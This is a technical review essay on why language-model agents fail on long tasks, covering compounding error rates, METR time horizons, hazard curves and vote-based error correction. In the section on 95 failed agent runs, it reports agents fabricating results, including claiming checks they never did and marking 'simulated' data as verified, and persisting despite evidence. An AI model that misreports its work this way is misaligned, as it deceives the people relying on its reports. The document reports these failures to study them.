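Self-conditioning cannot reduce the share of runs without errors, because it starts only after the first error, so it is not a reason to think p^n overestimates that share. By the chain rule, the share depends only on how accurate the model is while its history is still clean, which the condition with no planted errors measures almost directly. For the largest models, accuracy in that condition stayed close to perfect for 100 turns, so p^n, which assumes a constant hazard, may describe them fairly well. For the smaller models, the hazard rises with length, so predicting the share from their first few turns will give too high a figure.

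Self-conditioning can, however, distort estimates of p. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps while its history is clean and on 10% after its first mistake. Over 100 steps, 36.6% of its runs are free of errors, as p^n predicts for a 1% error rate. But someone who averages over all the steps in all the runs will measure an error rate of 4.3% and predict that only 1.2% of runs are clean. The measured error rate will also climb from 1% at the first step to 6.7% at the hundredth, even though the chance of an error after a clean history stays at 1%.

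The effect also matters when a run can recover or when partial success has some value. If a bookkeeper makes one mistake in a hundred entries, the ledger is still usable, but not if that mistake leads to twenty more.

### Does thinking cure it?

Qwen3 models did not self-condition when thinking was switched on, which made them reason at length before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not prevent self-conditioning.

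Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than to produce a likely continuation. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts fresh each turn. The models' reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers, which suggests that they may have added up all the words again from the beginning. If so, they avoided the errors by redoing the whole sum, which takes more computation with every turn.

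The cure may not extend to other tasks. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a wrong draft solution and examined the cases where they explicitly recognised that it was wrong. On the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than they had without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than it had without one, even after correctly rejecting the draft. *Pigeonholing* (2026) showed seven open-weight models wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions before they answered, and more than 75% of the wrong answers they chose were ones they had been shown.

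Thinking doesn't remove the effect of length either. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that reasoning models check their own work less often when the prompt contains a lot of extra text. Adding the words "Wait, let's check everything again" to reasoning produced under a long prompt improved accuracy, but it helped more when the extra text was removed first. In the two-state formula, a long context may lower the recovery rate c even if it doesn't change the error rate ε.

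### Cleaning up the history

If errors in the history cause more errors, removing them is an obvious remedy. Sinha and colleagues showed Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns, and the fewer turns it saw, the longer it stayed accurate. This works for a running sum because the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

Asking models to check themselves worked less well. Gemma3 models that rechecked their totals did better in the early turns, but the checking used up their context window and their performance collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Taking a majority vote over several answers at each turn helped Gemma3-12B only slightly.

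An agent's mistakes usually exist outside its history too. If it enters a wrong value in a database, deleting the record of that action doesn't change the value. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested how editing the history after such a mistake affects the agent's later work. They used a benchmark in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by querying tools and committing a value to each square. They froze 319 runs at a point where the agent had committed a wrong value, edited the history, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue for up to 24 steps. They then measured the share of the next two or three unfinished or wrong squares that ended up right.

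Leaving the error in the history and adding a truthful note with the correct value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. Rewriting the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value lowered it to 44%, compared with 50% for the unedited history. Both edits contained the right value, but the second gave the model no reason to go back and enter it. (The step limit may explain some of the gap, because 80% of the continuations with a falsified history used up all their steps, against 60% of those with the truthful note.)

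On a second benchmark, Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether a database change had happened and whether the agent's history recorded it as successful. A record of success lowered the completion rate from 45% to 28% when the change had not happened, and raised it from 38% to 49% when it had. These experiments show the effect of such mismatches but not how often they occur. The original runs on the grid benchmark give some idea of their frequency. Agents declared 1,074 of these runs finished, and in 393 of those the grid held a wrong value that the agent's history recorded as successfully set.

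### Two thousand steps in one answer

Sinha and colleagues measured how much work a model can do in a single turn by finding the longest list of words it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. The thinking models handled much longer lists.

| Model | Longest list at 80% | Accuracy per step implied by p^n | About one error in |
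|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% | 9,750 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% | 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% | 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% | 540 steps |

These results are from 2025, and several generations of models have appeared since, but models still need written reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates that GPT-5.5, when it must answer immediately, succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 3.0 minutes (uncertainty range 0.84 to 62 minutes).

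The implied accuracy of 99.99% assumes that GPT-5 performs 2,176 additions one after another and never corrects a mistake, so it doesn't measure how well the model adds two numbers. As Sinha and colleagues point out, a transformer could in principle add a long list in parallel, because the number of layers required doesn't grow with the length of the list. A thinking model can also add the numbers in groups and recheck a subtotal. The answer may therefore depend on a chain much shorter than 2,176 steps, in which case the accuracy per step could be lower than 99.99%.

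The version with one word per turn doesn't have this problem, because the model receives each word only after giving the previous total. Sinha and colleagues also had models multiply a series of 2 × 2 matrices in a single turn, a task thought to be impossible to do in parallel in the same way. The models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but could multiply substantially more with thinking.

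Splitting the same number of steps into turns of different lengths also changed the results, but not in a consistent direction. Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma3-12B did best with very short or very long turns and failed badly at lengths in between. No single value of p could describe either model at every turn length.

### Do agents decay faster than the formula?

An agent's work is less uniform than a running sum, because the agent chooses its own actions and its tasks vary in difficulty as well as length. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, and lists among its open questions whether any general theory can predict how reliable such agents are.

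*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) claims that success falls faster than the multiplication model predicts. The paper tests ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, grouped by how long a person would need. Average success was 76.3% on tasks of up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on those of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on those of 30 to 120 minutes, and 52.1% on longer ones.

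For their baseline, they assume that medium tasks have twice as many steps as short ones and long tasks four times as many, so they square the short-task success rate for medium tasks and raise it to the fourth power for long ones. They calculate this for only two models, and both fall below the baseline. The table extends the calculation to the averages and to two more models.

| | Short | Medium, predicted | Medium, measured | Long, predicted | Long, measured |
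|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 57.5% | 47.5% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 28.6% | 12.1% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 86.3% | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Mean of ten, predicted from the mean | 76.3% | 58.2% | 59.8% | 33.9% | 50.5% |
| Mean of ten, predicted model by model | 76.3% | 62.1% | 59.8% | 45.6% | 50.5% |

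On long tasks, the average and eight of the ten models are well above the baseline. Khanal and colleagues use one of these eight, Mistral Nemo, as an example of faster decay because of its result on medium tasks. Six models do fall below the baseline on medium tasks, which gives the claim some support, but success then levels off and rises slightly on the longest tasks.

The baseline is also doubtful. Long tasks take people at least six times as long as short ones, and using six instead of four would lower the prediction based on the mean to 20%. But human time is a poor guide to how many steps an agent needs. According to the same paper, a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a programming task of that length needs 15 to 25. On a measure that gives partial credit, programming scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest,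 while document scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Without a count of the necessary steps, we can't say whether the decay is faster or slower than p^n.

Khanal and colleagues explain the supposed extra decay by saying that agents tend to persist in their mistakes. Persistence can prevent recovery, but the multiplication model already assumes that no run recovers, so persistence could bring success down to the model's baseline but not below it. They also report that the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. This suggests that the long tasks were also harder at the start, and comparing different tasks can't separate that difficulty from the effect of length.

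### A rising error rate within runs

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) controls task length more directly, testing nine mostly older models on four kinds of artificial task at several lengths. The tasks included tracking account balances and following a hidden chain of links. A curve with constant hazard fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, accuracy stayed high and then dropped sharply.

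Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. But Mittal doesn't define how steps are scored. If a step counts as wrong whenever it inherits a wrong value, accuracy will fall within a run even if the model never becomes more likely to make a new mistake. Even with Sinha and colleagues' scoring, an average over all runs would include those that had already gone wrong, so self-conditioning alone could produce the decline.

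The success rates on the hidden-chain task are better evidence of a rising hazard. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with 8 links. With a constant hazard, it would have succeeded in 76% of runs with 16 links, but it succeeded in only 13%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% to zero, where a constant hazard would give 45%. Each figure seems to come from only about 15 runs, but these drops are too large to be noise. They look more like the threshold that Raju and Netrapalli found in arithmetic.

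The paper also reports an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success over 8 steps, but 0.61 to the eighth power is only 1.9%. Mittal may have averaged the separate curves for each combination of model and task, in which case a few nearly perfect combinations would raise the average success at 8 steps. If so, the 0.61 figure can't be used to predict how a particular agent will do.

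One of Mittal's results seems to conflict with the finding that a sliding window helped Gemma3-12B. When models saw a shortened history, with a summary of the current state carried forward, their success fell faster with length. The windows may have removed information that these tasks still needed, because shortening a history removes some of an agent's knowledge of what it has done along with some of its mistakes.

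Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. In the simulated physical tasks of *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate fell from 96% at the shortest level to 26% at the next. If the hazard were constant, the second level would have to be about 36 times as long as the first, or 13 times if the true score at the first level was one standard deviation lower. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of computer tasks lasting under 45 minutes, but no model exceeded 10% on tasks lasting 137 to 163 minutes.

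The software a model runs in also affects how much its performance declines over longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for working 3D scenes. GPT-6 Astra's scores at 13 steps were roughly a fifth of its scores on short sequences, but the decline was much smaller when the model ran inside OpenAI's Codex CLI, a program for coding agents. An error rate measured with one set of tools may therefore not apply to another.

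*Infrathon* (2026) compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs that used the same total GPU time, on tasks that involve speeding up AI software. The long run did better in nine of twelve comparisons, whereas the shorter runs should have done better if long runs mainly accumulated damage. GPT-6 Astra did better with one long run on all six tasks, but Claude Opus 5.5 did better with several short ones on three of them. An agent that is optimising a program can test each change and discard the bad ones, so most of its errors are recoverable. It also keeps what it has learned, which it would lose by starting afresh.

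### Inside 95 failed runs

Some agents fail at long tasks even though each decision is simple. Wang and colleagues mention Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business in which a run can exceed 20 million tokens. Some runs went well, but every model tested also had runs that derailed because the model misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop. Independent errors, the assumption behind p^n, would also leave some runs clean and ruin others, so this mix doesn't by itself show that errors breed errors. We have to look at what an agent does after its first mistake to tell the two explanations apart.

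In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error that led to failure usually occurred early. In the main group of 88 runs, it appeared at a median of 18% of the way through. In 37 of these, it came before the step that human annotators had marked as decisive, often because the plan contained a wrong assumption that the agent acted on at the later step. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the original errors were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a check the agent never did.

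This pattern seems to point the opposite way from Mittal's rising error rate. With a constant hazard, the median would be as early as 18% only if runs averaged about 3.7 uncorrected errors, and then only about 2% of runs would succeed. A system that succeeds more often than that must make more of its serious errors near the start. But failure itself lengthens a run, which makes the mistake look earlier as a share of the run, as with the agent that spent 81 turns waiting for Alex Turner's reply. Wang and colleagues warn that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

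In 74 of the 95 runs, the agent kept the wrong belief after the error entered and used it again. In 41 runs, an agent received evidence against the error and never mentioned the evidence, and in another 19 it acknowledged the evidence but carried on anyway. One agent whose job was to verify results noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

Even noticing a problem didn't help much. Agents or tools flagged one in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34, usually a retry or a new plan. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the agent repeated the same loop in another form. Wang and colleagues judge that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, and a restored agent would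 have repeated the error.

These findings are observational, and nobody reran the failed runs with the error removed. Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each one, and no human checked a sample of its records. The closest thing to an outside check is the human labels for the decisive step, which were within one step of the origin Claude chose in 59% of the 88 runs.

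One result came from a text search and didn't depend on Claude's judgement. In 26 of the 184 runs in the larger collection from which the 88 came, a content filter had crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The human annotators had blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of those failures.

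## Agent time horizons and the half-life hypothesis

It is hard to compare agents with p^n when nobody knows how many steps their tasks require. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, instead measured tasks in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

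The horizon does not measure how long a model can work on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's page of new measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the current suite it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report. Each model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

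P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), so the two horizons are closer together when the curve is steeper.

### Ord's half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simpler curve. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time, its success rate decays exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would then have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

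The half-life hypothesis applies the multiplication model to minutes instead of steps, which avoids having to choose a step size. It implies that one 60-minute task is exactly as risky as six 10-minute tasks that must all succeed.

The hypothesis also makes a prediction that doesn't depend on how good the agent is. With a hazard of λ per minute, the earlier horizon formula becomes −ln(s)/λ for a success rate s, and dividing one horizon by another cancels λ:

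- 80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322
- 99% horizon / 50% horizon = ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) = 0.0145, or about 1/69

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first results, had a time horizon of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough, given the noise, to the 0.322 that a constant hazard rate predicts. The exponential curves he drew over METR's data fitted about as well as the logistic ones, with one parameter per model instead of two. He also noted that the 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days. A hazard rate that halves every seven months would explain this, but so would any other success curve that keeps its shape as models improve.

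Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. But he claimed only that the hazard was roughly constant. He had not formally compared the two curves, and he did not know whether the pattern would hold outside METR's tasks, which mostly involve software.

In METR's data, people's success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would give about 0.4% at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the result might simply come from combining data on people of different ability.

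### What later horizons show

METR's later figures for the best models are further from 0.322. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original suite, a ratio of 0.09. It gave Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, so the ratio is at most 0.19.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted the logistic curve to METR's public data and reports the steepness for each model, which gives more ratios. These are for six of the ten most capable models that Zhao analysed on METR's newer suite:

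| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | 80% horizon (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 218 | 55 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 241 | 42 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 294 | 52 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 465 | 63 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 664 | 68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,029 | 129 | 0.13 |

All ten ratios are between 0.10 and 0.25, below the 0.322 that a constant hazard predicts. The 0.09 figure for Opus 4.5 is too low. METR (2026) explained in a note on modelling assumptions that until March 2026 its fitting procedure included a penalty that made every curve too shallow. For strong models, this raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% horizon. Zhao's fit has no such penalty and gives Opus 4.5 a ratio of 0.25 on the original suite, counting only tasks that the model attempted at least twice.

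The measurements are also very uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's original 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a post on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) asks readers to take that interval seriously. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of the tasks takes longer than 30 hours, so there is little evidence about the task length at which a very capable model's success rate falls. A few tasks can also change estimates in this range substantially. Without the tasks that METR has made public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

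### How much of the ratio comes from the curve

METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same fitted curve, and the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon, (1/4)^(1/β), depends only on the curve's steepness, β. As a result, a model that gets better at long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because its curve becomes shallower.

Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted slope shallower. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon therefore rose from about 0.10 to at least 0.22.

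Errors in the human times flatten the curve by putting some short tasks among the long ones and vice versa. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four. A rough correction for these errors raises Opus 4.6's ratio to 0.17.

The curve can also miss the data badly. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its 50% horizon of 59 minutes, succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours. It failed all the tasks of two to four hours, and these failures pulled the whole curve down. The 0.25 ratio that Ord took as support for a constant hazard came from this curve.

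METR got its best predictions for unseen tasks by giving every model the same steepness, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that this improves on METR's usual method. So the differences between the models in the table may be mostly noise, and we shouldn't read much into Opus 4.6's low figure. But the shared steepness gives every model a ratio of about 0.19, which is still well below 0.322, and none of the corrections above brings Opus 4.6 up to 0.322.

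### Does the hazard fall?

A ratio may be low because an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/λ)^κ), to METR's data. Here λ sets the scale, and κ determines whether the hazard stays constant during the task (κ = 1), falls (κ < 1), or rises (κ > 1).

Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model. The best models clustered between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had a κ of about 0.37. He concluded that models overcome problems as they go, though less well than people do. The Weibull curve fit better than METR's logistic curve for seven models and worse for seven.

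This persuaded Ord to give up his assumption of a constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted that agents do better than he had predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. He was puzzled that Opus 4.5 had an ordinary κ even though its 80% horizon was so short compared with its 50% horizon. The penalty that METR removed a month later probably explains part of this.

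But a hazard curve pooled across many tasks can fall even if the hazard is constant within each task, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Such differences can also look like recovery in the test that Miranda proposed. Suppose half of the tasks have a per-step accuracy of 99.9% and the other half 98%, and no run ever recovers from an error. Over 100 steps, success averages 52% (90.5% on the easy tasks and 13.3% on the hard ones), whereas p^n with the average error rate of 1.05% gives 35%. Among the runs that are still free of errors, the error rate drops from 1.05% at the first step to 0.34% after 100 steps. It drops even though the agent hasn't improved, because most runs on the hard tasks have already failed and 87% of the surviving runs are on easy tasks.

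The 80% horizon of this mixture is 23 steps and its 50% horizon is 111, a ratio of 0.21. That ratio is in the middle of the range for real models, even though the hazard is constant within each task.

Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao proves that a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can reproduce exactly any Weibull curve with κ of at most 1, and any logistic curve whose ratio is 1/4 or less. If difficulty varies enough, tasks with rising hazards can produce the same curves. In Zhao's simulated example, every task had a constant hazard, but the fitted κ was 0.53. We therefore can't determine from Hamilton's values, or from any other pooled curve of this kind, whether individual runs recover from errors, however precisely METR measures the curve.

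METR's tasks vary a lot in difficulty, even at the same length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all of these tasks had been equally hard, each run would have been close to a coin toss, and six runs of the same task would have agreed only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set, where all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases. The expected figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and success depended only on the task's length.

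### Running the same task twice

As in Miranda's test, repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If a task has a constant hazard, doubling its length squares the chance of success, and so does requiring success in two separate runs. Succeeding twice on a one-hour task should then be as likely as succeeding in a single run of a two-hour task. This holds even when tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the one-hour and two-hour tasks have the same mix of difficulties. In the example above, an agent succeeds in both runs on 41.8% of the 100-step tasks and in a single run on 41.8% of the 200-step tasks.

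If the hazard falls during a task, the matching length is more than double. If the hazard rises, it is less than double.

Zhao applied this test to METR's data. For the ten most capable models on the newer suite, the best estimates of the matching length were only 1.3 to 1.7 times the original length, and the 95% interval excluded a doubling for nine of them. It also excluded a doubling for all five leading models on the original suite. In Zhao's main analyses, no model had an interval entirely within the range that indicates a falling hazard.

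The result is less secure than those counts suggest. When the analysis included only tasks that people had timed, none of the ten intervals excluded a doubling. Runs that METR launched together may also share a software fault that makes them agree for reasons unrelated to the task. Zhao tried to avoid this by comparing runs from different batches. All five intervals on the original suite still excluded a doubling. On the newer suite, only five of the ten models had enough data, and three of their intervals excluded a doubling.

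We would expect a rising hazard if errors caused more errors, as they did in the running sums. But METR never runs the same task at two lengths, so applying its data to individual runs requires assuming that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues. The long tasks may instead be harder from the start. Zhao accepts that both explanations fit the data, and proposes cutting the same task to several lengths and running each version repeatedly.

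If an agent always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the others, two successes on a task are as likely as one, so the matching length is the original length. METR's data are partway towards this extreme, which suggests that many failures happen because the agent lacks an ability the task requires, whereas in Ord's model they result from bad luck over a long series of steps.

Human minutes are also a poor substitute for steps. An agent with a half-life of ten minutes should succeed at 87% of two-minute tasks and only 12.5% of thirty-minute ones. But when Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty, they found that average difficulty for AI systems barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are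 tenfold increases.

### How long until 99%?

These disagreements matter most for people who need reliable agents, because curves that nearly match at success rates around 50% differ widely at 99%. The table shows what each curve implies for a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The last two columns give the time until its successors can complete 12-hour tasks 99% of the time, if the curve keeps its shape as horizons grow.

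| Curve | 99% horizon | Fraction of 50% horizon | Wait if horizons double every 7 months | Wait if they grow tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 10 minutes | 1/69 | 3.6 years | 1.8 years |
| Logistic, same steepness for all models | 3 minutes | 1/240 | 4.6 years | 2.4 years |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 37 seconds | 1/1,160 | 5.9 years | 3.1 years |
| Logistic, Opus 4.6's own steepness | 22 seconds | 1/1,950 | 6.4 years | 3.3 years |

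*METR Time Horizons* reports tenfold growth as the recent rate and forecasts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027. The steepness in each row comes from a different fit, so the rows don't isolate the effect of choosing a logistic or a Weibull. Ord reports that the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic estimate. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

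Whichever curve is right, a model that fails 1% of trivial tasks never succeeds more than 99% of the time, so it has no useful 99% horizon. METR tried a version of its curve that caps success at 99.5%. With the shared steepness, that cap would cut the 99% horizon from 3 minutes to about 80 seconds.

METR does not publish 99% horizons. It estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than its whole suite contains. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

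Someone who wants an agent for one particular kind of task may not have to wait for the average to reach 99%, because the agent may already be reliable at that task. But six successes in a row, which GPT-5 might have on the tasks it always passed, are too few to show that it is reliable. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 74% chance of passing all six runs. To rule out a success rate below 99% with 95% confidence, the user would need about 300 runs without a failure.

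## A million-move puzzle and the choice of step size

Nobody knows how many steps METR's tasks take, but the minimum number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi is known exactly. The player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the task while the rules stay the same. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575. To have an even chance of completing the twenty-disk puzzle without a mistake, a solver needs an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves.

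### A dispute about eight disks

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models to write out every move. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, and giving them an explicit method made little difference. One objection was that long solutions don't fit into a model's context window. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move came far too early for that to be the cause. It came at around move 40 with eight disks, which take 255 moves, and usually within the first 100 moves with ten disks.

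A constant error rate explains part of this. If half of all runs go wrong by move 40, each move is 98.3% accurate, and p^n gives a 1% chance of solving eight disks. But p^n gives only 34% for six disks and 58% for five. According to *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), models had a high success rate up to five or six disks. So accuracy seems to have stayed high for longer and then dropped faster than p^n predicts, as in Raju and Netrapalli's tests.

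The best-known reply is *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* by Lawsen and C. Opus, the language model Claude Opus (Opus and Lawsen, 2025). They asked several of the same models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a preliminary test. They also argued that the number of moves is a bad measure of difficulty because each move in this puzzle is a trivial decision.

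These results are compatible because writing a short program tests knowledge of the method, while writing out the 32,767 moves for 15 disks tests execution. Sinha and colleagues drew the same distinction.

### One move per call

Meyerson and colleagues built a system called MAKER to carry out the twenty-disk solution without error. They split the task as finely as they could, so that each call to a language model makes one move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a method. The method is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model returns its move and the resulting position, and the software passes both to the next call. The prompt leaves out the earlier history, so the model can't copy bad patterns from it.

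Before the full run, the researchers measured error rates on a random sample of moves. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, the model they eventually used, was wrong on 0.22% of moves. At that rate, a full run would contain about 2,300 errors, and the chance of a perfect run, calculated as p^n, would be about 1 in 10^1003.

MAKER reduces the error rate by discarding any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted and asking again, whereas many systems try to repair such replies. Replies longer than about 700 tokens had an error rate of around 10%, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model misread the position early on and then contradicted itself repeatedly until it ran out of tokens. The program that reads the replies also rejects any position that doesn't contain each of the twenty disks exactly once. This check goes beyond formatting because writing it required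 knowing what a possible position looks like.

The second method is voting. MAKER keeps sampling replies until one answer, meaning a move together with the resulting position, is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that only one wrong answer competes with the right one, and that the replies err independently. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image, with every vote swapped, that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The mirror image has k more wrong votes and k fewer right ones, so it is (ε/p)^k times as likely. The right answer therefore wins with probability

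1 / (1 + (ε/p)^k)

The table gives the result for ε = 0.0022.

| Lead required (k) | Errors per move after voting | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 455 | about 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 206,000 | 0.6% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 93 million | 98.9% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1 in 42 billion | 99.998% | 4.0 |

Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

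Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes the error rate about 450 times smaller, so a task can be about 450 times as long at the same reliability. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and the total work grows as s × ln s. Liu and colleagues find the same growth when a step is accepted if most of several noisy checks approve it. If every check must approve, the work can grow as a higher power of s, because longer chains need more checks and a right answer is then more likely to fail at least one.

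A model's error rate affects the total cost more than its price does. For a 95% chance of success, Meyerson and colleagues projected a cost of $3,500 with gpt-4.1-mini. The smaller gpt-4.1-nano costs a quarter as much per token, but it got 35.7% of moves wrong, so it would need a lead of 29 votes and cost $41,900 in total. The open-weight gpt-oss-20B got 3.6% wrong and needed a lead of six, but its price was low enough to bring the projected cost down to $1,700. Llama-3.2-3B got every move wrong, so no amount of voting would help.

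If a wrong answer wins a vote, the next call starts from a wrong position and the run can't recover. The multiplication model still applies, with each voted move as one step. But voting makes the horizon much longer, so that a run has an even chance of success at about 65 million moves.

### Were the errors independent?

The voting formula assumes that errors in different replies to the same move are independent. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 moves, and no move was wrong both times. At an error rate of 0.22%, each run would contain about 22 errors. If a move that went wrong once had more than a 13% chance of going wrong again, at least one repeat would have been very likely. So most errors weren't systematic, but the test can't exclude a repeat rate of 10%, which is 45 times the average error rate.

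The full run contained some repeated errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on one or two moves at most. The actual number was higher, and much higher when long replies counted and the software repaired malformed ones. Discarding long and malformed replies barely changed the average error rate, but it removed many of the repeated errors, which voting can't handle.

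Move 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The correct move took disk 2 from the third peg to the second. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read the third peg's list from the wrong end, treated disk 14 as the top disk, and put disk 13 on it. These replies gave the same move but wrote disk 13 at different ends of the list, so they counted as different answers, which split the votes for the wrong move.

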